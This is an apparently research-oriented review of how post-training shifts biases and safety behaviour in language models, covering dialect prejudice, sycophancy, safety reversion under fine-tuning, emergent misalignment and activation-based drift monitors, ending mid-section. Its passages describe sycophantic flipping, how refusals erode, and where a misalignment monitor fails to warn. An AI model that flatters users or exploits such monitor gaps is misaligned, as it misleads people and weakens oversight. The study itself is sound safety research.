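In an earlier study, published in 2024, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and Standard American English, and compared the traits the models associated with the speakers. According to *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), they found little prejudice when race was named directly but substantial prejudice when only the dialect hinted at it, particularly in models trained with human feedback. They tested finished models that differ in many ways, so they couldn't isolate the effect of that feedback.

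Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore trained their own. They used tweets in African American English, xᵢ, and translations with the same meaning in Standard American English, yᵢ. Each went into a prompt such as "He says '…'. He is", and the score for a trait t was

$$q(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid x_i)}{p(t\mid y_i)}$$

If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A model without dialect prejudice would score near 0 on every trait. Llama 3 8B instead associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English.

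Preference training barely altered this pattern. The team tried DPO, ORPO and RLOO (a reinforcement learning method that, like PPO, trains a model on its own scored answers) with Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. They also tried longer training and two other preference datasets. To see whether more exposure to the dialect would reduce the prejudice, they trained on a translation of Anthropic's data into African American English, but the overall pattern remained. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern of prejudice, which also remained after DPO. Associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more easily.

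Translating the examples changed their dialect but kept their meaning, so training on them didn't directly reward fairer judgements of the people who speak that dialect. The kinds of preference training the team tried left the prejudice largely unchanged, but this doesn't show that RLHF can't remove it. The team also used LoRA throughout, and full fine-tuning might have changed more.

Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had much more training, came closer to treating all traits alike. But nearly all its scores were negative, meaning it associated most traits, good and bad, with Standard American English. Barnhart and colleagues describe this as a new bias. The model may instead have become less likely to continue African American English with any trait word, which wouldn't favour either group.

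The team also reports that SFT before preference training makes a model's biases harder to change. With DPO alone, the trait scores for texts with matched meaning changed by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031. With SFT first, they changed by 0.053, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The standard deviation is more useful than the average because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which traits the model prefers for which dialect. It was smaller with SFT first in all six comparisons of traits and jobs.

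So DPO rearranged the associations less when SFT came first. But the comparison doesn't establish "hardening", which implies that the biases had become more resistant to change. A model that has had SFT already writes in the format of an assistant, so it may have less to learn from DPO, and all its associations may change less, prejudiced or not. To test for hardening, researchers could also track neutral associations and train both versions to the same reward. The study also measured only output probabilities, so the internal representation of the dialects could have changed without affecting these scores.

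### Biases that alignment seems to create

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is a different kind of bias because base models often show very little of it. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy and six related biases in five model families. Each bias involves a misleading cue in a multiple-choice prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply from the model.

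A model "flips" if it answers correctly without the cue but gives the cue's wrong answer with it. It "resists" if it answers correctly both times. We calculated the share of flips among all flips and resistances from the study's counts:

| Family | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 7.6% | 65% |
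| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 24% |

Qwen was the exception because later training made it less suggestible, roughly halving its rate of flipping. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. This might explain the difference, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't test whether it did.

To look for the biases inside the chat models, the team computed the difference of means between flipped and resisted prompts. These directions predicted flips on question sets not used to compute them, with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82 per model. Subtracting a cue's direction while the model answered corrected 7% to 20% of the flips, compared with under 5% for a random direction. The directions therefore affect the answers, but subtracting them left most flips uncorrected.

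Base models rarely flip their answers, so they provide too few examples to find a direction from. Gupta and colleagues instead labeled each prompt by whether the chat model had flipped on it, ran the same prompts through the base model, and tested whether its activations already separated the two groups. The activations might separate them only because the chat model flips on harder questions, so they repeated the test without the cues. The difference between the two AUROCs measures how much the cue adds to the separation.

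This difference was only 0.01 to 0.09 in the four families other than Qwen. Most of it came from the user's suggested answer, for which the AUROC was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For five of the other cues, the difference averaged 0.03. Pretrained models may therefore register a direct suggestion without following it, but show little sign of how they later respond to the other cues.

Gupta and colleagues estimate that alignment makes the signal three to five times stronger. But they compare the cue's contribution in base models with the chat models' full margin over random directions, and that margin could include differences in question difficulty. Running the no-cue control on the chat models too would make the two numbers comparable.

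### How much of the low cosine is noise?

The directions from the four base models had an average cosine of only 0.04 to 0.10 with those from the chat models (0.19 for Qwen). It would be easy to conclude that alignment had created almost entirely new directions, but errors in estimating the directions also lower the cosine. If the errors in the two models are independent, then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\cos(\hat d_{\text{base}},\hat d_{\text{chat}})\approx\cos(d_{\text{base}},d_{\text{chat}})\,\sqrt{r_{\text{base}}\,r_{\text{chat}}}$$

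The hats mark estimated directions, and r is the expected cosine between two separate estimates of the same direction. In the Llama chat model, directions for the same cue from different question sets had an average cosine of 0.47, which we can use as a rough value for r. This value is probably somewhat too low, because the question sets differ. There is no such figure for the base models.

If r were also 0.47 in the base model, two identical directions would have an expected cosine of 0.47, so noise could explain little of the drop to 0.10. If r were 0.05 in the base model, the expected cosine would be only 0.15, which is close to 0.10.

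A simple simulation suggests that such a low value is possible. It draws 300 flipped and 500 resisted examples from two round clouds of points in 1,000 dimensions. With centres 2 standard deviations apart, r is about 0.43 and the estimated direction gives an AUROC of about 0.82 on new examples, similar to the chat models. With centres half a standard deviation apart, r is about 0.05 and the AUROC is about 0.53, close to the base models' average of 0.54 for the five cues other than a suggestion. With these two values of r, the chat and base estimates would have a cosine of about 0.14 even if both models used exactly the same direction.

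Noise in the direction also makes the probe underestimate a weak signal. In the second case, the exact direction would give an AUROC of about 0.64 instead of 0.53.

However, the errors in Gupta and colleagues' two estimates probably aren't independent, because both use the same prompts and labels. If the two models represent those prompts similarly, chance differences between the groups shift both estimates the same way and raise the cosine. Averaging over several question sets would also reduce the noise. The low cosine could therefore reflect a new direction, a poorly estimated old one, or both. Checking how well two halves of the data agree on each base direction would help settle this. Until then, the rarity of flips in most base models is better evidence that alignment strengthens these biases than the cosine is.

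### The jump at SFT

OLMo-2's public checkpoints can narrow down when the susceptibility appeared, which comparing only base and chat models can't do. Of the questions the model answered correctly without a cue, it flipped on 5.3% as a base model and 57.7% after SFT. The directions predicted flips about as well after SFT (AUROC 0.755) as in the final model (0.759). They still rotated somewhat during DPO and RLVR, with an average cosine of 0.83 (about 34 degrees) between the SFT and final directions.

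OLMo-2 also became much better at recalling information from its prompt at the same stage. The two changes may be related, because a model that learns to rely more on its prompt may also rely more on the irrelevant parts. A hiring experiment fits this idea. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested OLMo checkpoints on job applications and found that age bias clearly worsened at SFT and hardly changed afterwards. The weight the model gave to applicants' qualifications also increased most at SFT.

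Models can make greater use of the prompt without having one shared "follow the context" direction, though. Gupta and colleagues trained a single direction on all but one of the cues, then tested it on the cue they had left out. In every case they tested in Llama and Qwen, it predicted flips less well than that cue's own direction did. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggestion and for a fake earlier reply pointed partly away from each other (cosine −0.25). Removing one kind of sycophancy may therefore do little to reduce another.

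Alignment can also create biases opposite to the usual stereotypes. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* cites a 2026 study in which instruction-tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, while base models showed much weaker effects. A test that checks only for less favourable treatment of women would miss the preference for female applicants.

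### Inherited habits and new ones

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) separated inherited preferences from new ones across the training stages of Olmo 3 7B. They studied arbitrary choices, not social prejudice. For example, the SFT model said "Monarch" all 30 times it was asked for a random popular butterfly.

The team asked for each of 4,442 such choices directly, then in 30 everyday scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. A choice counted as biased if one answer made up more than 65% of the direct replies. To measure how strongly this answer persisted across rewordings, they multiplied its share of direct replies by its share of scenario replies. They called the bias deep if the product was above 0.40, and shallow otherwise.

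| Checkpoint | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After SFT | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After DPO and RLVR | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Almost all the growth was in shallow biases, while the number of deep ones stayed roughly stable. The deepest biases of the SFT model matched the base model's favourite answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the shallowest. Many deep biases therefore seem to come from pretraining, while later stages seem mostly to add biases tied to particular wordings. Individual deep biases still changed, and over a third of the deepest had a different favourite answer in the base model.

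Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. Their results from rewriting the system prompt support this better than their results from fine-tuning. The rewritten prompt removed about 15% of the deep biases and 23% of the shallow ones. Training the SFT model with LoRA to give varied answers cut deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, but there were fewer deep biases to begin with, so the proportional reductions were almost the same, at about 42% and 41%.

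Individual neurons provide some evidence that social biases persist through post-training. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) identifies neurons that raise the probability of a stereotyped answer relative to an alternative. Switching them off lowered bias scores by 22% to 85% in three chat models, so the bias was still active in those models and partly depended on these neurons. The neurons' distribution across layers barely changed between Olmo 3's post-training checkpoints. This doesn't show that the same neurons were involved throughout, or that their effects stayed equally strong.

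Correcting one bias can also worsen another. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that training three models to be fairer about gender raised their average accuracy on fairness questions by about 3%. But all three became less accurate on questions about physical appearance that left out the information needed to answer them. When questions included that information, the gender training improved accuracy on the other attributes too. An average over all attributes and both kinds of question would hide the drop in accuracy on physical appearance.

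### Gender in models that don't generate text

The result closest to erasure comes from encoders such as BERT, which turn text into activations for search or classification but don't write answers. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) measured how easily a probe could learn a person's gender from BERT's activations for a short biography.

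Their measure gives a higher score when a probe learns from few examples. The probe trains on a first block of biographies and predicts the genders in the next, then trains on both blocks and predicts the genders in a third, and so on. The better its predictions, the fewer bits are needed to transmit the correct labels. Without a probe, sending 1,000 labels with two possible values takes 1,000 bits. If the probe reduces this to 50 bits, the compression is 20. Higher compression means that gender is easier to read.

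In BERT-large, last-layer compression, which is higher when gender is easier to read from the activations, was 23.08. Pretraining with rewritten gendered words reduced it to 11.98, but applying the same method to an already trained model only reduced it to 20.34. In the smaller BERT-base, further training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, raised compression from 23.47 to 24.63, yet the model's scores on all three bias benchmarks improved slightly. From output tests alone, the debiasing would have appeared to reduce the role of gender, even though gender had become easier to read from the activations.

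Ordinary fine-tuning had a larger effect on the activations. After the team trained the encoders to predict occupations from the biographies, gender became much harder to read, especially in the last layers. Compression was often lower than in a network given the same fine-tuning from random weights. Sorting people into 28 occupations doesn't require information about their gender, so the network could discard much of it.

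This result does not show full erasure, because it measures how easily a probe learns gender, and some information can remain even when the probe learns slowly. The result also may not apply to chat models, which need information about gender to write about people correctly.

Less gender information doesn't guarantee fairer predictions either. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases in BERT models. This can happen even when gender information decreases. If fine-tuning halves c from 2 to 1 but triples b from 0.5 to 1.5, the bias grows from 1 to 1.5. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that the bias in fine-tuned encoders may come mainly from the new classification layer, but they didn't test this directly.

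### What happens to a debiased model later?

Searches found only a few studies that follow a debiased model through further training, and these mostly test small, older models at the end of the process. *GRADIEND* (2025) tests a debiasing method combined with fine-tuning on a pronoun task. When the fine-tuning came after the debiasing, GPT-2 lost the benefit, but DistilBERT, a small encoder, kept it. For most of the other models, fine-tuning alone reduced the bias, and debiasing added little.

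*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) also fine-tuned debiased versions of BERT and GPT-2 on new tasks before testing them for bias. The new debiasing method did at least as well as an older one. But comparing two debiased models after fine-tuning doesn't show how much of the original improvement either kept. To measure that, researchers would need to train a debiased model and an untreated copy on the same data and test both for bias at several checkpoints.

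Current chat models can become less fair even when the new training data looks harmless. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning raised the rate of unacceptable answers about gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. Every training example was appropriate in its own domain, but the models carried the behaviour over to situations where it was wrong. It is unclear from these figures whether the training uncovered an old bias or taught a new behaviour. A borrowed-label probe could help by testing whether the original model's activations already separated the prompts that the fine-tuned model later answered badly from the rest.

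## How does later training move the concepts behind safe behaviour?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model comply with more harmful requests. In the models tested so far, this training shifts activations partly towards those of a model that follows instructions but never learned to refuse. Training on bad examples from one narrow field can have a broader effect, making a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions. The two kinds of training shift activations in partly the same direction, but the evidence so far suggests that the changes are not the same.

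### A direction towards a more permissive model

A "helpful-only" model has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse any. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, compare such a model with a safety-trained one. If $\mu_S$ is the safety-trained model's average activation on a set of harmful requests, and $\mu_H$ is the helpful-only model's average on the same requests, the reversion direction is

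$$v_{\text{rev}}=\mu_H-\mu_S$$

The refusal direction described earlier instead compares harmful with harmless requests inside one model.

No helpful-only checkpoint of Llama 3.1 is public, and the chat model may never have passed through such a stage. Poppi and Lukas therefore built nine substitutes by training the base model for 50 steps on ordinary conversations with refusals filtered out, using three datasets and three random seeds for each. The directions from these nine models had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.86.

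Some of that agreement comes from the geometry, because all nine directions start at the same safety-trained model. Three points scattered independently in a space with thousands of dimensions form a nearly equilateral triangle, so the directions from one point to the other two have a cosine of about 0.5.

The first version of the paper, *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), applied the idea more broadly, including to the return of unlearned capabilities. The later version limits its claims to safety.

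### Does harmless training follow this direction?

Poppi and Lukas fine-tuned the 8B chat model on general instructions, school mathematics or answers in a fixed data format. They measured its average activation on 128 harmful requests after 1, 20 and 100 steps. If $u_k$ is the movement between two neighbouring checkpoints, $\Delta$ is the total movement from the start and $\hat v$ is the reversion direction scaled to length 1, their score is

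$$A=\frac{\Delta\cdot\hat v}{\sum_k\lVert u_k\rVert}$$

It equals 1 if the model moves straight along the direction, and 0 if it makes no net progress along it.

Random directions would be too weak a baseline, so the team took the difference between the two models on each prompt, subtracted the average difference, gave each remainder a random sign and added the results. The resulting directions have a realistic spread but lack the average shift towards the helpful-only model.

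After four exploratory runs, the team finalised the test and trained five more models. The five models' combined score was 29.5%, while 95% of the comparison directions scored below 6.8%. Each of the five runs also passed separately. Harmless training therefore consistently moves models along the reversion direction, though it also moves them a good deal in other directions.

The test doesn't show that this movement is related to safety. The helpful-only and fine-tuned models had all just received a short round of training on ordinary data, while the starting model came from Meta's much longer process. Any short training might weaken habits specific to the finished chat model, such as its usual way of opening an answer. Both groups would then move in a similar direction for reasons unrelated to refusal. Poppi and Lukas acknowledge that their comparison can't exclude such shared shifts. A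 useful control would be a reference model trained in the same way on conversations that include refusals.

In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the drift after 500 steps was closer to the direction of the helpful-only model (a cosine of about 0.77) than to that of the base model (0.56), so the models weren't simply turning back into base models.

### What a correlation of 0.958 can show

The team also tested four of the Llama 3.1 8B runs, two on general instructions and two on mathematics, by giving each checkpoint 500 harmful requests and having another model judge the answers. Across the 12 checkpoints, the share of unsafe answers tended to rise with the cosine between the drift and the reversion direction (rank correlation 0.958).

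This is weaker evidence than 12 independent experiments would give, because both quantities tend to rise during training, as with the features that grew alongside the reward under GRPO. In the same data, the step number alone has a rank correlation of 0.74 with the share of unsafe answers, so Poppi and Lukas treat the 0.958 as a description of the runs.

The bends in the curves are more informative. In one run, unsafe answers fell from 34.6% at step 20 to 19.4% at step 100, and the cosine also fell, from 0.77 to 0.73, which a shared upward trend can't explain. But the first step is evidence against a link between the direction and unsafe answers. After that step, the four models had already covered about 45% of the distance they would travel along the direction in 100 steps, yet unsafe answers had risen only from 2.8% to an average of 3.2%.

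The training method also mattered. After 100 steps of training on mathematics, 13.8% of answers were unsafe with full fine-tuning and 2.3% with LoRA. The LoRA figure was slightly lower than before this training.

### Opposing and reinforcing the movement

An intervention gives stronger evidence because researchers change the movement themselves and compare models after the same number of steps. To oppose reversion, Poppi and Lukas added a penalty to the task's loss:

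$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\max(0,p)^2$$

Here $p$ is how far the activations on 16 harmful requests have moved along the reversion direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does not apply to movement in the opposite direction. In separate runs, a different term rewarded the model for moving along the reversion direction. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after 100 steps on harmless instructions, averaged over three runs.

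| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reversion opposed | Reversion reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.2 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 24.6 | 5.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.4 | 15.7 | 6.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.8 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.2 | 17.2 | 9.9 | 33.8 |

The three conditions rank in the same order in all six models. A second judge rated far more of the 8B Llama's answers as unsafe, including 45% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its ranking was the same. The models predicted held-out instruction data about as well with the penalty as without it, so the penalty didn't work by preventing learning.

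However, when the team applied the same kind of penalty to five random directions in a later set of runs on Llama 3.1 8B, four of them also reduced unsafe answers. The average reduction across all five was 9.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the reversion direction in the same set. But the random directions were much less predictable. One reduced unsafe answers to 1.3% and another raised them to 42%, compared with 26% after ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage of the reversion direction is that the team knew beforehand which way to push.

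Each random penalty was active for only one logged step, so a single early change to the activations may be enough to affect how safe a model is 100 steps later. If so, the experiment shows that training is sensitive to early movement, but provides weaker evidence about whether continued reversion makes the model unsafe.

Safety rehearsal mixes the new task with the safety-trained model's own safe answers to harmful requests. Because this method doesn't use the reversion direction, it provides a separate check on it. The rehearsal updates pushed against the direction at all 16 checkpoints tested. Over 100 steps, rehearsal cut movement along the direction by 31% in Llama and 30% in Qwen.

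Unsafe answers fell by much more, from 20.7% to 0.4% in Llama and from 18.5% to 1.9% in Qwen. So on this test, a model can keep about 70% of the reversion and still answer safely. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, rehearsal reduced unsafe answers only from 63% to 29% in Llama and from 58% to 41% in Qwen. Reversion appears to contribute to unsafe behaviour, but it doesn't appear to be the only factor.

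### Recognising harm and refusing

Poppi and Lukas calculated how a small movement along the direction would change the probabilities of an answer's first word. In the safety-trained Llama, words such as "Sure" and "Here" became more likely relative to words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" for all 64 harmful requests tested. But many of the words whose probability rose most were neutral, such as "What" and "Well", so the movement mainly made the model less likely to start with a stock refusal.

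This fits an explanation by Qi and colleagues, which *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites. They argue that safety training is fragile because it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, where later training can easily change the probabilities. A model could then stop refusing even if its activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how sensitive the model's safe answers are to changes in its weights. Harmless fine-tuning left the internal representation of safety in place but disturbed the late feed-forward layers that turn it into a refusal. Training for reasoning may do the same. The speaker in the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* describes removing neurons associated with reasoning from a model trained this way, after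 which its rate of harmful answers dropped sharply. This suggests that training had not deleted the safety mechanism, because removing other neurons shouldn't restore a deleted one.

These results agree with the finding that chat models build refusal largely from features the base model already had.

### Does pretraining pull a model back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason why safety training might come undone. They treat a language model as a compressor, since better prediction of a text allows shorter encoding of it. Suppose a model learns from a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, a small alignment dataset $D_2$ and an even smaller new dataset $D_3$. As $D_3$ grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly it compresses them, and $l$ is the size of $D_3$ relative to $D_2$,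 then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast. The team calls this effect elasticity and compares it to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more under the same force.

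The theorem describes a model that fits all three datasets jointly, but real models learn them one after another, and the order matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* cites a two-task experiment by Ung and colleagues, in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. Ji and colleagues say the proof's main limitation is that it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data.

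In one experiment, they saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. They take this as evidence that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it forward to a later one. But the two directions use different texts, and the earlier checkpoint's answers may be easier to predict. Some of the gaps are also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

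Their rebound experiment is more convincing. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. Starting out safer could explain the faster drop, but not the lower final score. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The second round of data was deliberately unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show that harmless training would have the same effect.

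*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether returning a model to its original behaviour erases the effects of earlier fine-tuning. Researchers trained models on one dataset, reversed the behaviour with another, and picked checkpoints whose behaviour had returned to the base model's level. These models still assigned the first dataset a higher probability than the base model did, and the gap was generally larger after longer training on that dataset. Models may tend to revert towards their pretrained state, but that tendency can't by itself explain why this effect of the first training remains.

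*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual examples and finds that those with large gradients cause more reversion. This is consistent with elasticity, but the one-step formula also predicts that larger gradients move other activations further.

### How a harmless update could bend towards harm

If only a few directions in weight space matter for safety, an update for an unrelated task should be nearly perpendicular to them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training can start out perpendicular but then curve towards those directions.

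A two-weight example shows how. Suppose weight x helps with the new task, weight y controls refusal, and the task's loss is −x − cxy. Training starts at x = y = 0, where the gradient pushes only on x. As x grows, the cxy term begins to reward growth in y as well. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the damage to safety is λy²/2, it comes to

$$\frac{\lambda c^2t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16. Safety seems stable at first and then fails quickly. Someone who checked only the first update would find no movement in y and wrongly conclude that the task was safe.

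Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which sets a lower limit on the damage early in training if three conditions hold. Safety must depend strongly on a few weight directions, the first update must nearly avoid those directions, and the curvature of the new task's loss must bend the training path towards them. They call this damage structurally inevitable, but it is inevitable only where all three conditions hold. They didn't measure the bending in real models because doing so would take too much computation.

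A search for the small set of sensitive directions, using gradients from 100 safe answers, found that a few directions dominated. The sample size could partly explain this. If each answer contributes one gradient, 100 answers can reveal at most 100 sensitive directions, even though the estimate allowed for up to 4,096.

The team also built an overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights along the sensitive directions. When they fully fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. It didn't track harmfulness clearly when they used LoRA. The score can only be computed after fine-tuning, because it depends on the final weight change.

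Poppi and Lukas's measurements don't fit the idea of a harmless start very well, because so much of the reversion happened in the first step. However, they measured activations, while the theory concerns weights. Their runs also had no learning-rate warmup, which makes the first step unusually large. *When Safety Routing Breaks* adds another complication by finding that safety training makes a model less sensitive to weight changes. A few directions could still be much more sensitive than the rest, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other.

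### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security flaws, could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on poor medical or financial advice made models about as harmful as fine-tuning on openly harmful examples did.

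Researchers can use persona vectors to look for such broad changes inside the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they start from a written description of a trait, automatically collect activations with and without it, and take the difference between the two means. Subtracting this vector suppresses the trait. Comparing checkpoints along the vector can also show whether training is unintentionally strengthening the trait. Later work combined ten such vectors, one for each end of the five traits in a common personality model.

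### Tracking seven traits through training

In a larger test of this idea, researchers tracked seven alignment-related traits during LoRA fine-tuning of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The traits included honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). At each checkpoint, they measured how far the average activation had moved along each trait's direction.

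One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in those numbers. Overlap between the trait directions could produce this result even without a single axis of misalignment. If every pair of the seven directions had a cosine of 0.75, random drift would also put about 79% of the variation on one axis. The 78.6% is therefore informative only when compared with the overlap between the directions.

The ability to predict misalignment is better evidence. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier on runs with four datasets, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs with three others. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. The classifier missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms, with an AUROC of 0.989. The checkpoints came from only 36 runs, so they are weaker evidence than 468 independent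 tests would be.

Simpler measures did worse. The size of the drift alone missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints, and the main axis alone missed 19%. Seven directions for style, such as humour and formality, missed 37%, and seven random directions missed 44%. A comparison method based on persona vectors missed only 4% but raised false alarms on a quarter of the safe checkpoints.

A matched experiment on extreme sports gives the clearest evidence that the content of the training data matters. The researchers trained the same models on the same questions, with dangerous answers in one set of runs and harmless answers in the other. The harmless runs drifted 72% as far as the dangerous ones in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. But at most 0.46% of the models' answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. A monitor that measured only the size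 of the drift could easily have flagged both sets of runs.

### Where the monitor fails

The monitor seldom gives advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behaviour crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. It is still useful for choosing which checkpoints to test more thoroughly, because reading activations takes less compute than generating and judging answers.

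How well the classifiers detect dangerous checkpoints also depends heavily on the training setup. Classifiers built on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning, partly because the drift levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 steps under LoRA. A classifier from the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to Qwen 14B, but refitting it on that model's own runs reduced the misses to 16%.

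Refitting didn't solve the problem for models that were already misaligned at the start. The monitor measures drift from the starting model, so if that model is unsafe, a lack of further drift can be falsely reassuring. The monitor also needs examples of dangerous training in its own training set. It missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints after the researchers removed the data on harmful advice and extreme sports.

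The seven traits also don't explain misalignment in general. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together worked as well as all seven, but the traits that contributed most were almost completely different from one model to another. The tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, so the method may not work with reinforcement learning or with models that deliberately hide their behaviour.

### Are the two patterns the same motion?

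There is some evidence of shared movement. Harmless and dangerous training on extreme sports both moved the models along the same main axis. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used an SAE to compare misaligned models with controls. The feature that weakened most was one the researchers associate with the model's helpful-assistant persona. Other strongly affected features concerned answering questions and giving advice. So emergent misalignment, like reversion, involves losing part of what later training had added.

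The end points differ, though. A helpful-only model complies with harmful requests but otherwise behaves like an ordinary assistant, whereas a model with emergent misalignment can give harmful answers to harmless requests. Returning to the helpful-only state also shouldn't weaken the assistant persona much, because the helpful-only models had trained on assistant conversations too. Bad data most likely causes some of the same reversion as harmless data, plus a further shift that harmless data doesn't cause.

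To test this, researchers could train copies of one safety-trained model on matched harmful and harmless answers, as in the extreme sports experiment. The difference between the two final average activations,

$$v_{\text{harm}}=\mu_{\text{harmful data}}-\mu_{\text{harmless data}}$$

removes whatever both kinds of training have in common. Its cosine with the reversion direction, measured on the same prompts and compared with the agreement between repeated runs, would show how far the extra movement points the same way. Unlike the nine helpful-only directions, these two don't share a starting point that would raise the cosine automatically.

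The researchers could then oppose each movement during the other kind of training. If emergent misalignment is a form of reversion, a penalty on reversion should prevent most of the misalignment, even when the training data is harmful. A penalty on $v_{\text{harm}}$ should likewise stop harmless training from making a model comply with harmful requests more often. If the movements are separate, each penalty should mainly affect the corresponding behaviour. Both penalties would have to work better than many random directions, since four of the five random directions that Poppi and Lukas tried also made the model safer.

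Another test would be to run the same training on a helpful-only model, which has no safety training to lose. If harmful data also made that model broadly misaligned, reversion couldn't be the cause.

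## Do image generators and image-and-text models drift too?

Fine-tuning shifts concepts in image-and-text models much as it does in language models, and researchers have measured these shifts in the models' activations. For image generators, the main evidence comes from the images they produce, which can show that an erased concept has returned but not which part of the model had stored it.

### Twenty kinds of bus

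A multimodal language model describes pictures or answers questions about them. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small connector network maps them into the language model's activation space, and the language model processes them like text tokens. *Capsule Lens* tracked one such model under PPO. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) studied another, LLaVA, in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*. They used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning on three sets of captions chosen by keyword: about 27,000 mentioning places, 21,000 colours and 5,000 feelings.

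To find concepts without labels, the team took one word at a time, such as "bus", and collected the model's activations for it across many pictures. They sorted these into 20 clusters with K-means, a method that assigns each activation to the cluster with the nearest average. They treated each cluster's average as one concept. Multiplying that average by the model's output matrix gives the words it makes most likely, which describe the concept.

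The team then matched each original concept with the nearest one in the fine-tuned model and compared their words. Some concepts had become more specialised, others had kept their theme but gained new words, and a few had changed so much that the original was effectively gone. After training on places, the concepts for "bus" included words such as "District" and "Crossing", which weren't among the keywords used to choose the captions.

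Some of the apparent losses may come from the clustering. K-means produces 20 clusters however the activations are distributed, and its result depends on its starting points. Clustering the original model's activations twice, from different starting points, would show how many concepts seem to disappear even when the model hasn't changed.

The team also followed a simpler multimodal model through successive checkpoints. Its concepts became steadily less similar to their original versions during fine-tuning. Two of the concepts for "dog" were about hot dogs, and these changed less than most of the others.

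### One shift for each concept

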